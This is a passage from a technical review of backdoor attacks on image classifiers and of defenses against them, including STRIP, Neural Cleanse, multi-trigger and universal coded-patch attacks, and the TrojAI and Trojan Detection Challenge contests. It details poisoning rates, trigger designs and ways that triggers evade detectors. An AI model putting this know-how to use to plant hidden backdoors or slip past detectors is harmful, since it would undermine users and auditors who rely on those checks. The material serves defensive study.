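*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes STRIP and SCALE-UP as "increasingly insufficient" against newer attacks and follows the input picture through every layer. A stamped frog starts out close to other frogs and ends up among the airplanes. At each layer, the method sorts clean reference pictures by how close their signals are to the input's, then records how far down the list the first picture of the predicted class appears. For a genuine airplane, that picture is near the top at every layer, while for the stamped frog its position is erratic in the middle layers. Activation clustering used a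 similar contrast in the last hidden layer to search a training set.

On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of an earlier version of this idea fell below 0.7 when the user had fewer than 100 clean pictures, because the nearest airplane picture can rank first and still be far from the input. Le and colleagues add a distance limit for each layer and assign the worst rank to any picture beyond it. They report near-perfect detection with only five clean pictures per class.

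Both newer methods need access to the network's internals, but STRIP and SCALE-UP do not. These older tests are therefore still the relevant ones for a customer who can only send pictures and read answers, and the evidence against them comes mainly from faint, source-specific or adapted triggers, not the ordinary stamp. Scaling has also been applied to other kinds of model. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) uses it on the attention signals inside text-to-image models, where the suspicious input is a written prompt.

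Other recent work inspects the model instead of testing its inputs. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) argues that input tests don't suit an audit of a finished model, because the auditor may have no pictures. Its method feeds random noise into the last part of the network and checks whether the outputs reveal a backdoor. Qiu and colleagues also prefer to inspect the model, because the user does that once, while an input test has to run on every picture the model classifies.

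An input test also detects a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it can't show in advance that a model is clean. When it correctly flags an input, however, the user has a picture with the real stamp on it. A user who also has the model's weights could then retrain the model on pictures with that stamp and correct labels. This would avoid a problem with Neural Cleanse, whose repair can fail when the trigger it recovers differs from the real one.

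## Several triggers and several target classes in one model

Neural Cleanse and STRIP suit a model with one stamp and one target class, but training can give a model several stamps or several target classes. A second stamp still works if something covers the first, and a second target class lets the attacker choose which wrong class the model predicts.

### Several patches for one class

Wang and colleagues trained a German traffic-sign classifier with nine white 4×4 squares that all led to the same class. The squares were in the four corners, at the four edges and in the center, and each succeeded more than 90% of the time. A single run of Neural Cleanse recovered and unlearned only one of them, as expected, because the search stops at one small patch that works on every picture.

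The defender can repeat the search and the unlearning. Three rounds lowered the success rate of all nine squares to below 5%. The same procedure brought the attack success rate below 1% for digits, 5% for the YouTube faces and 4% for the public figures. Since three rounds were enough for nine squares, unlearning one square must also have weakened others. The squares differed only in position, so the network probably detected them with some of the same filters. Nine patches that look different might take more rounds.

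The entropy test in STRIP also detected stamped pictures when several triggers shared one target class. Gao and colleagues made ten patches in the shapes of the digits 0 to 9 and trained a CIFAR-10 network to send all of them to one class. Every patch succeeded 100% of the time, and the entropy scores of clean and stamped pictures did not overlap. A stamped picture carries only one of the ten patches, so the test works as it does with a single trigger. Clean accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 88.3% for a network without a backdoor.

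### A separate patch for each class

Gao and colleagues also gave each of the ten patches its own target class. The attack again succeeded every time, and clean accuracy was 87.2%. STRIP separated clean from stamped pictures perfectly for most classes. It did worst on "airplane", missing 0.1% of stamped pictures at a false rejection rate of 0.5%.

This design is much harder for Neural Cleanse, because the outlier test compares classes with one another. Suppose a ten-class network has three infected classes with mask norms of 12, 13 and 14, and seven clean ones with norms of 54, 55, 56, 58, 60, 61 and 63. The class with norm 12 has an anomaly index of 5.9, far above the cutoff of 2. With five infected classes, with norms from 12 to 16, and five clean ones, with norms of 56, 58, 60, 61 and 63, the median is 36. This is halfway between the two groups, so all ten classes are about equally far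 from it, and the index for norm 12 drops to 0.7. If more than half the classes are infected, the clean ones become the outliers, but the test does not flag them because their norms are large.

In practice the test failed before half the classes were infected. The table gives the largest number of infected classes that Wang and colleagues could still detect.

| Model | Classes | Infected classes detected | Share of classes |
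|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |
| Public figures | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |

A likely reason is that the norms of clean classes vary more than in the example. Each infected class adds another large distance to the list, which raises the median distance and so lowers every index.

On the traffic signs, Wang and colleagues' search still recovered the correct patch for every infected class, and each of these patches was smaller than those for the clean classes. They could therefore skip the outlier test and unlearn the patches for all classes. When all 43 traffic-sign classes were infected, this lowered the average attack success rate to 2.8%.

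Wang and colleagues found that the digit, traffic-sign and public-figure networks could learn a patch for every class with no effect on clean accuracy, although they had assumed that attackers would leave most classes clean to reduce the risk of detection. Only the YouTube network reached a limit. Its average attack success rate dropped noticeably once more than 15.6% of its classes, or about 200 people, had a patch. Wang and colleagues see this as a maximum capacity for backdoors. The limit may be partly due to the network's second-to-last layer, which has only 160 neurons for 1,283 people.

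### One patch whose variants select the class

An attacker can also use one patch and change its appearance to choose the target class. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attack of this kind, One-to-N, whose trigger is a small square in the bottom-right corner. The square's brightness determines the target class.

A linear classifier can't learn to label pictures "cat" when a square in the corner is half bright and "ship" when it is fully bright, even if the corner is always dark in clean pictures. To turn a picture of a ship into "cat", the half-bright square must add more to the score for "cat" than to the score for "ship". To turn a picture of a cat into "ship", the fully bright square must do the opposite. But doubling the brightness doubles both contributions, so the class that gains more at half brightness also gains more at full brightness.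 A network with ReLU can avoid this contradiction with a unit that stays at zero until the square is more than half bright.

Brightness is probably a poor way to select the target class with a printed sticker, because shade or a different exposure could change the class. Patterns of black and white squares are easier to tell apart. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, used such patterns to target all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their patch is a grid of 30 squares in the top-left corner that covers 3.8% of the image, and each class has its own pattern. They derived the patterns from the features of an existing classifier, so classes with similar features have similar patterns.

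In the comparison, each class has an unrelated patch of 30 randomly colored squares, in the same place and at the same size. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over all target classes, for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

| Poisoned pictures | Per class | Share of training set | Coded patches | Random patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% |
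| 8,000 | 8 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% |

Coded patches for different classes share squares, so a poisoned picture for one class also helps the network learn the patches for other classes. Random patches have no shared squares, so the network has to learn each one from its own few examples. It learned them only late in training, after about 70 epochs, when it was already overfitting.

The average success rate of the coded patches leveled off below 100% because some classes shared a code. Thirty black or white squares allow about a billion codes, but two classes with very similar features can still get the same one. Success rates also varied widely between classes, with a median of 98% and a minimum of zero when 2,000 pictures were poisoned.

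Schneider and colleagues tested whether poisoning some classes makes the attack work better on others. They put a single poisoned picture in each of 100 classes and varied the number in the other 900. As that number rose, the success rate on the 100 classes went from almost nothing to over 70%. It was still 68% when they concentrated the other poisoned pictures in only 100 other classes, with 4,600 poisoned pictures in total. Carefully checking the training pictures of one important class therefore doesn't show that the class is safe. With random patches, poisoning other classes did not help.

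On larger datasets, Schneider and colleagues kept the number of poisoned pictures at 12,000:

| Classes | Poisoned pictures per class | Coded patches | Random patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 99.7% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 3 | 91.8% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 2 | 47.3% | 0.02% |

Their abstract describes control of models with up to 6,000 classes at a poisoning rate of 0.15%, but at that size the attack failed more often than it worked. Across both tables, random patches succeeded with six or eight pictures per class and failed with five or fewer. The share of poisoned data doesn't explain this, because it was about 0.4% both when 5,000 pictures failed on 1,000 classes and when 12,000 worked on 2,000. A minimum number of examples per patch would explain the results better, although the two experiments used different networks.

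None of these ImageNet-1K backdoors lowered clean accuracy. The backdoored networks scored 68.9% to 69.4%, compared with 68.5% for one trained on clean data. However, a person can easily notice the patch. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize visible universal triggers as easier to detect and use faint ones instead.

### Patches that work only together

In the reverse design, N-to-One, the model should give the target class only when several triggers appear in the same picture. A linear classifier could behave this way because each patch adds to the target's score through the weights. If the correct class leads the target by 20 points and each patch adds 8 points to the target, two patches add only 16, which is too little, while three add 24 and change the answer.

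Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect of combining triggers on CIFAR-10, using three faint marks, one in each color channel. One mark alone succeeded about 25% of the time and all three together 90%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Each poisoned training picture carried only one mark, so the network never saw them combined, which supports the idea that their effects add up. The marks were not stamps, so the figures may differ for visible patches.

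### All-to-all on photographs

The all-to-all rule worked on more than 99% of stamped digits in the BadNets experiments. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) tested it on CIFAR-10 in networks that carried ten triggers at once. Three of these were stamps: a single pixel, a BadNets checkerboard and a patch from the Trojaning Attack. Each trigger had its own set of poisoned images. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, averaged over two convolutional networks and two vision transformers.

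| Pictures per trigger | Rule | Single pixel | Checkerboard | Trojan patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | all-to-one | 94.0 | 100 | 99.7 |
| 500 | all-to-all | 83.3 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| 50 | all-to-one | 75.2 | 100 | 91.3 |
| 50 | all-to-all | 38.1 | 65.5 | 59.4 |
| 25 | all-to-one | 52.1 | 96.4 | 82.4 |
| 25 | all-to-all | 12.0 | 28.3 | 20.2 |
| 10 | all-to-one | 10.6 | 42.8 | 33.9 |
| 10 | all-to-all | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

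The all-to-all rule therefore needs far more poisoned pictures. Li and colleagues suspect that shifting every label by one creates overlaps that disrupt the link between trigger and target. A simpler explanation is that the network has to learn ten separate rules, one for each class. Fifty poisoned pictures provide only five examples of each rule, and ten pictures provide only one.

With many poisoned pictures, clean accuracy seems to limit the all-to-all success rate, as it did on the digits. With 500 pictures per trigger, ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 90.7% and an all-to-all success rate of 86.0% for the checkerboard. The larger transformer had a clean accuracy of 98.5% and a success rate of 98.0%.

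The same pattern appears on a set of 20 ImageNet classes with 26,000 training pictures, 10% of them poisoned. A ResNet-50 that classified 75.5% of clean pictures correctly followed the all-to-all rule on only 47.8% of pictures with the checkerboard, while the all-to-one version worked on 90.2%. For a transformer with 93.7% clean accuracy, the rates were 91.6% and 97.9%. The Trojan patch was weak under every rule on this dataset, so its failures are little evidence about the all-to-all rule in particular.

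### Whether triggers coexist or overwrite one another

Ten triggers can work in the same network with little interference. Li and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 containing ten triggers with single-trigger versions, all at a total poisoning rate of 10%. Clean accuracy was 92.9% with ten triggers and averaged 93.1% with one. The checkerboard succeeded 100% of the time in both cases, while the single pixel succeeded 94.5% of the time in the ten-trigger network and 96.6% on its own. Each trigger in the ten-trigger network had only a tenth of the poisoned images, so adding triggers did not require poisoning more images.

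Similar triggers can conflict if they lead to different classes. In another version of the experiment, the target classes were random, and the checkerboard's average success rate fell to 51.6%. Another trigger, a slightly altered copy of the checkerboard, had a rate of 41.8%. Both rates were nearly 100% when all triggers led to the same class. Li and colleagues conclude that other triggers easily influence fixed patterns. The two rates add up to about 93%, which suggests more specifically that the networks could not tell the two patterns apart and split their answers between the two targets.

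Triggers are less stable when they are added one after another. Li and colleagues continued training one ResNet-18 and added a new trigger every ten passes. The single-pixel trigger's success rate fell from 91.9% to 41.0% after they added the checkerboard, and to 2.5% after they added the Trojan patch. The checkerboard's rate later fell to 45%, then returned to 100% when they added a different trigger. They attribute this recovery to similar pixel patterns in the two triggers.

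The losses are hard to explain from the method as described. Its formula keeps the earlier poisoned pictures in the training set when a new trigger is added, so the network should have continued training on the old triggers. The steep losses would make more sense if the later training stages left those pictures out. Ordinary forgetting could then account for part of what looks like overwriting, and a control that continued training on clean pictures alone would separate the two.

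### When the answer depends on the picture

Source-specific and all-to-all stamps don't give the same answer for every input, which both defenses rely on.

Wang and colleagues tested the pairwise version of Neural Cleanse on a digit network with one infected pair of source and target classes and found the backdoor. For ten classes, this version needs 90 searches instead of 10. For the YouTube faces, it would need about 1.6 million, which would take about nine months on one graphics processor at the speed of the original searches. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer search would multiply the original computation by only the logarithm of the number of classes, but they did not evaluate it.

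Searching by pairs should in principle also help against an all-to-all backdoor. With ten classes, this backdoor infects 10 of the 90 pairs, so most pairs are clean and the infected ones can stand out. The search would not help against the universal patches, which infect every pair because they can send any class to any other.

For STRIP, Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to classify stamped images from seven source classes as "horse". It did so for 98.2% of stamped images from those classes, but also for 19.7% of stamped ships and 12.4% of stamped trucks, which were not source classes. Clean accuracy fell to 85.6%, 2.7 percentage points below the network without a backdoor and the largest loss among their multi-trigger and source-specific models.

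The entropy scores of clean and stamped pictures had visibly different distributions, but Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP appears ineffective here because setting the cutoff would require stamped pictures. The test may even have been an easy case for STRIP. About seven in ten of the pictures used for blending come from source classes and another one in ten shows a horse, so most blends still favor "horse". With a single source class, most blends would contain evidence for a class that the stamp does not affect, and the predictions would probably vary more.

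STRIP also did worse on the universal patches than on ordinary stamps, although these patches work on pictures of any class. Schneider and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.989 for a BadNets stamp on CIFAR-10 in tests by Guo's group. With false alarms on 10% of clean pictures, STRIP still missed 39% of stamped ones. This may be because the network has to recognize the pattern of a coded patch as well as detect the patch. Blending another picture over the grid lowers its contrast, and a few misread squares can turn the code for one class into the code for another.

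### Later detectors and repairs

Li and colleagues tested four detectors on their ten-trigger networks: Neural Cleanse and the newer UMD, MM-BD and RNP-U. All four did well when every trigger led to the same class. Their AUROC fell by nearly 50% under the all-to-all rule and by about 40% with random targets, probably to not far above chance. None of them could identify the target classes under either rule. RNP-U, which makes the network unlearn its ordinary features before looking for a backdoor, was the best throughout. Seven of the ten triggers were not stamps, so the detectors might do somewhat better on networks with only stamp triggers.

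Repair also worked less well under the all-to-all rule. Adversarial neuron pruning removes the neurons that most easily cause errors when their weights change slightly. With 500 clean pictures, it cut the success rates of the three stamps to at most 2.2% when they all led to one class, but with the all-to-all rule the stamps still worked 73% to 77% of the time. Pruning also lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 9 points. Li and colleagues report better preliminary results from combining an unlearning step with a second method, such as pruning or retraining. They brought attack success to 3% or less and kept clean accuracy above 90%, but don't specify which label rules they tested.

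Repair was hardest for the universal patches on ImageNet. Schneider and colleagues gave each method about 12,800 clean pictures and stopped it if clean accuracy fell by more than two points. In the network trained with 2,000 poisoned pictures, Neural Cleanse lowered the success rate from 80.1% to 70.1%. Retraining on clean pictures alone lowered it to 70.3%, so the recovered patch added almost nothing. Neural Cleanse may have unlearned only the patch for the most suspicious class, although the other 999 classes had patches too. With 5,000 or more poisoned pictures, neither method lowered the rate by more than about one point.

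Schneider and colleagues did not try Wang's remedy of unlearning a patch for every class, which would take 1,000 searches. Retraining could remove the backdoor from the network trained on 2,000 poisoned pictures, but it required about 40% of the clean training data, or 512,000 pictures. Someone with that many verified pictures could train a new network on them instead.

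## Detection contests and benchmarks built on stamped triggers

Researchers who propose a defense usually train the models they test it on, so they choose the trigger, its size and the network. This makes their results hard to compare. When Abad and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, it found a stamp in a very deep network and missed one in VGG-19, while Qiu and colleagues reported the opposite. In a contest, the organizers train many models and hide backdoors in some of them, and other teams have to say which ones.

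### How TrojAI works

TrojAI is a backdoor detection contest with more than two dozen rounds. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced it in 2019 and started it in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built most of the models and ran the tests. NIST's *Trojan Detection Evaluation* introduces the problem with stop signs that carry yellow squares and are labeled "speed limit sign", as in the BadNets experiments. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists 19,264 trained models, about half of them backdoored. Roughly a third of the models belong to the five rounds on detecting backdoors in image classifiers. The rest include language models, object detectors and programs that recognize malware.

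In each round, NIST published a training set of models labeled as clean or backdoored and kept the test and holdout sets private. Teams sent in their detectors as software containers, which NIST ran on machines without an internet connection. For each model, the detector returned the probability of a backdoor. The teams never saw the hidden models, so their detectors had to work without human help. Like the customer in BadNets, the detector was given a model that someone else had trained.

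### Polygons on invented road signs

The first round used a varied form of the BadNets stamp. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* describes models that distinguish, with over 99% accuracy, five invented traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads. The trigger was a polygon with 3 to 12 sides in a single random color, placed on the sign.

NIST varied three factors to see which made a backdoor hard to detect. It used three network designs, polygons covering about 6% or 20% of the sign, and poisoned images making up about 10% or 50% of the target class. If the five classes were the same size, the poisoned images made up about 2% or 10% of all training images. None of the three factors predicted how well the detectors did.

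This is consistent with the strong effects of size and poisoning rate that Abad and colleagues found. They measured whether a network learns the stamp at all, whereas NIST built its triggers to work almost every time, so its data include hardly any combinations too weak to plant a backdoor.

Because of a software bug, two of the 100 test models and four of the training models were labeled as poisoned but had no trigger. Even a perfect detector could therefore have lost points on the two test models.

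The second round added Instagram-style color filters, which tint the whole picture, for example in sepia. The models in NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* have 5 to 25 classes and span more than 20 network designs, and the trigger affects one class, two classes or all of them. Polygons cover 2% to 25% of the "image area", which presumably means the area of the sign, since a polygon covering 25% of the picture would not fit on the smallest signs, which fill 20% of it.

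| Round | Training models | Test models | Holdout models | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | one-color polygons |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 | polygons or filters |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 | adversarial training |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 | adversarial training, up to two triggers per model |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 | up to four triggers per model |

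In adversarial training, the developer also trains the network on pictures with small, calculated changes and their correct labels, so that such changes fool it less easily. NIST's *Round 3 Test Dataset* and *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describe the models of the December and February rounds as adversarially trained. The organizers used this method because detectors were confusing patches that fool a clean network with triggers that activate a backdoor. The two look alike from outside the network, and these false alarms troubled the teams throughout the program.

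TrojAI also made the stamps conditional. Some worked only on one source class, some only in a certain part of the picture, and some only in a certain color. To teach the network a class condition, NIST also stamped signs from other classes and left their labels correct.

### Scoring a detector

TrojAI initially ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which for one model is −ln p, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that answers 0.5 for every model scores 0.69. NIST set the target for the early rounds at about half that, 0.345.

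The cross-entropy score depends on a detector's confidence as well as whether its answers are right. A detector that is right about every model but only 60% confident scores 0.51 and misses the target. One that is always 90% confident and wrong about one model in ten scores 0.33 and meets it. In the August 2020 round, one team's detector scored 6.19, about nine times the score from answering 0.5 every time, although it ranked backdoored models above clean ones more often than chance. It must have been very confident in some of its wrong answers.

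Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid values near 0 and 1. The organizers eventually switched to AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

Neither measure reflects how rare backdoors may be in practice. If a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, nine in ten of its alarms are correct in a contest where half the models are backdoored. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than one in 100 of its alarms would be correct.

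### How well the detectors did

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program. They list results for inversion methods from three teams, and the best ones in the image rounds were:

| Round | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
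| September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.48 |

Detectors probably improved somewhat over the first four rounds even though their AUROC stayed nearly constant, since the models became more varied. In the last round, detectors from outside these three teams did better. Nineteen detectors from one such team averaged 0.96.

The contest also produced faster and more careful versions of Neural Cleanse. K-Arm, a detector from the Purdue team, switches among classes during its search, repeatedly choosing which to work on by how small its patch already is and how fast the patch is shrinking. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, the detector that stimulates single neurons.

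Ex-Ray, another detector from the same group, reduces false alarms from clean classes that are easy to reach with a patch. When a search finds a patch that makes the classifier label images of class A as class B, Ex-Ray compares the internal signals that the patch changes with those that normally distinguish A from B. If the two largely overlap, it treats the patch as a natural feature of class B and does not report a backdoor. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17% to 41%.

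### Stamps were harder to find than filters

Reese and colleagues also studied which models the detectors got wrong. For each of the better detectors, they trained a simple decision tree to imitate its answers, then measured how much each property of a model affected the tree.

The September 2022 round covered 96 detectors from six teams. Their accuracy on backdoored models was more than 20% lower when the model had no filter trigger, so polygons were harder to find than filters. The reverse is common in academic comparisons. STRIP, for example, detects nearly all visible stamps but does no better than guessing on a slight warp of the whole picture.

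The difference is likely due to how many triggers a detector has to consider. The August 2020 data set lists five filters by name, so a team could apply each one and check the classifier's outputs. A polygon can have almost any shape, color and position, and may work on only one source class. TrojAI's filters also change the picture strongly, unlike a warp that people can barely see. Whether a trigger is local is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to detect, which also depends on how faint the trigger is and how much the defender can guess about it.

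The effect of the poisoning rate is less clear. Reese and colleagues write that detection in the February 2021 round became harder as the poisoned share rose, but in their conclusion on the same round they list low shares among the difficult cases. They concede that the 300 or so models they analyzed are a tiny sample of about 900 million possible combinations of settings. Detectors were 76% accurate on September 2022 models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% accurate on the others, which is consistent with outlier tests being weak when there are few classes to compare.

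### Calculated patches on clean models

The evaluators also checked whether TrojAI's clean models had weaknesses that amount to accidental backdoors. For the September 2022 models, they computed patches that would make a model misclassify one class of sign as another. The patches that resembled the contest's stamps covered 5% to 15% of the sign.

In backdoored models, this search often found the real trigger. Of the patches that worked more than 80% of the time and started from a class with a trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as the trigger, and most looked like the original polygon. When the evaluators excluded these recovered triggers, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool. The remaining patches of this size on the sign apparently never reached an 80% success rate, whereas the trained triggers worked almost every time.

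Larger patches make it harder to tell a backdoored model from a clean one. A 48×48 pixel patch in the top-right corner covers only 3.5% of a 256×256 picture, but it fooled clean models at consistently high rates. The evaluators think the network treats the patch as the main sign. The pattern had to be calculated for the model, since a black square or random noise in the same place did nothing. Finding a small patch that works most of the time is therefore not enough to show that someone planted it.

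### Detectors that learn the contest

A detector trained on hundreds of labeled models could learn how NIST makes its models instead of what a backdoor looks like. To test for this, Reese and colleagues ran detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on one another's models. One team's detectors did well on the December models and poorly on the other two sets. The Purdue team's submissions carried over better with each round, and by February 2021 some also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. The test is mild because all three rounds used road signs and similar networks.

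The object-detection rounds, in which models find and label several objects in a picture, provide more direct evidence. In the August 2022 round, the better detectors correctly classified 94% of the models trained for fewer than four passes through the data, but only 75% of the others. They correctly classified 92% of the models trained with batches of at most four pictures and 81% of those trained with larger batches. These settings are not part of the trigger, but they may go along with other differences between the models, so the gaps don't prove that detectors relied on them. This round used only two network designs and one data set, which Reese and colleagues believe favored detectors trained on labeled models. A later round with more variety was harder for such methods.

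The organizers took several steps against this problem:

- They trained models from scratch where they could. A model fine-tuned from a public one stays close to the original, so a detector can look for the backdoor in the difference between the two.
- They shrank the published training sets over time, in some rounds to a single clean and a single backdoored model.
- They used the holdout models to see whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. In the February 2021 round, scores were often better on the published models than on the test models, but not better on the test models than on the holdout ones.

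These steps do not address which triggers reach the contest. NIST generally kept only models whose backdoor worked nearly every time. In two language rounds, evaluators later tried the detectors on models with weaker backdoors. In one round, the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05. In the other, four detectors that had scored perfectly did worse by varying amounts, and the worst fell to roughly random guessing. The evaluators did not repeat the test on image models, so it is unknown how detectors would handle a stamp that works only half the time.

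### Repairing models

In 2024, TrojAI added a round in which teams had to remove backdoors from image classifiers. It scored them by fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (clean accuracy after) / (clean accuracy before)

A repair that lowers the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 98% to 96% has a fidelity of 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.88. Fidelity does not reflect whether the repaired network gives stamped pictures their true labels, which BackdoorBench measures as robust accuracy.

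SRI reports a fidelity of 0.97 for a method that corrects a network's internal signals while it classifies an image, compared with 0.52 for simple pruning. SRI trained the correction program on 288 earlier TrojAI models, all road-sign classifiers and half of them backdoored. The final round tested the method on models of the same family, but few users have hundreds of models so similar to the one they want to repair.

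Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem. They find that a detector built for one kind of AI often fails on another, and that methods that examine only the weights are fast but stop working well on large models. They recommend combining several safeguards, such as checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs and monitoring during use.

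### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The organizers of a 2022 contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, looked at stamps that are deliberately hard to detect. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), their overview, notes that few earlier studies had examined such triggers. The contest had five tracks in two rounds. In the first round, teams could:

- say which networks had a backdoor,
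- name the target class of a backdoored network,
- reconstruct its trigger, or
- build backdoored networks that detectors would miss.

The second round tested the winning entry of the last track against the detectors from the first.

The triggers were either patches modeled on BadNets or whole-image patterns modeled on the blended attack of Chen and colleagues. The organizers altered both to make them harder to detect but kept their success rates high. The models were small convolutional networks, wide residual networks and a simple vision transformer.

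One of the organizers' baseline detectors shows why an ordinary stamp would have been too easy to detect. It puts random triggers on pictures, averages the network's class probabilities, and measures the entropy of the average. Many backdoors react to patterns that only roughly resemble the real trigger, so random triggers often activate them. The predictions then concentrate on the target class, and the entropy is low. Because this baseline averages before taking the entropy, it avoids the weakness in STRIP's formula.

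The other baselines were Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, which trains a classifier on the responses of many clean and backdoored networks. According to the organizers' forum post *Test Leaderboards Released & Workshop Schedule*, Neural Cleanse and ABS performed about as well as MNTD. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* reports that participants greatly improved on strong baselines in both detection and reconstruction. Since the networks were new to everyone, these gains are better evidence of progress than a team's results on its own models.

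According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), teams in the reconstruction track submitted a reverse-engineered trigger for each network, and the organizers compared it with the hidden original. This comparison tests whether a patch matches the original, not only whether it works. For example, the patch that Neural Cleanse recovered from the face recognizer was much smaller than the original square trigger, so it would count as a success in detection but not in reconstruction.

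### Why the stamp became the standard test

A recovered stamp is easy to compare with the real one. If a search recovers a 4×4 stamp one pixel too far to the left, the two stamps share 12 of the 20 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 0.6. A color filter cannot be compared this simply because it has no outline. NIST's August 2020 data set includes a file with the trigger's shape for every polygon model but none for the filter models.

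Stamps are also easy to make and reliable, which matters when organizers need thousands of backdoored models. An image classifier for TrojAI took five to ten hours to train on a high-end graphics processor, so the 1,584 models of the December 2020 round would have taken one processor roughly one to two years. Each failed attack wastes a training run, and a large visible stamp at a high poisoning rate rarely fails. A program can also draw the stamps and record their color, size and position, so the organizers can later check which properties made detection hard.

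Stamps are also the most realistic triggers for detectors that work on camera pictures. Reese and colleagues point out that someone can stick a patch on an object, whereas a whole-picture trigger would require changing the entire scene. Patches therefore dominate in backdoors for object detection, and the August 2022 and February 2023 rounds used them.

These advantages matter less to an attacker who works on image files directly. Someone who poisons a web data set can apply a faint pattern or a warp as easily as a square, and doesn't need a trigger that others can reconstruct. Testing only stamps would favor defenses that assume a small, fixed patch. Neural Cleanse performed perfectly on the MNIST test by Yu and colleagues, in which every trigger was a BadNets stamp, but did much worse on their data sets with other triggers.

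### Which triggers a new defense has to face

Newer inversion methods no longer assume that the trigger is a patch. FeatureRE, from a team in the TrojAI program, searches for a trigger in a network's internal signals as well as in the pixels. Its tests include BadNets and WaNet, which warps the whole picture. Reese and colleagues report that FeatureRE has a detection accuracy of 93%. UNICORN, from the same group, transforms the picture into another form, such as its frequencies, and searches there for the part that the trigger replaces. In that form, a pattern that covers the whole picture can replace only a small part. The group tested UNICORN on eight attacks, and the triggers it recovered worked 95.6% of the time on average.

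Papers from 2025 and 2026 usually follow this practice. Yu and colleagues tested their detector on up to ten kinds of attack, and Karayalçin and colleagues examined stamps alongside warps and faint patterns. Such tests still include stamps, mostly as the attack that every defense is expected to catch. An average over all the attacks can hide the fact that a defense catches every stamp but misses every warp, so results are most informative when reported separately for each trigger.

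Even a list of ten triggers can be narrow, because most of the tests use one trigger with one target class, although the detectors that Li and colleagues tried did much worse under the all-to-all rule. TrojAI's conditional stamps partly addressed this using only polygons, by varying which class, location or color activated the backdoor.
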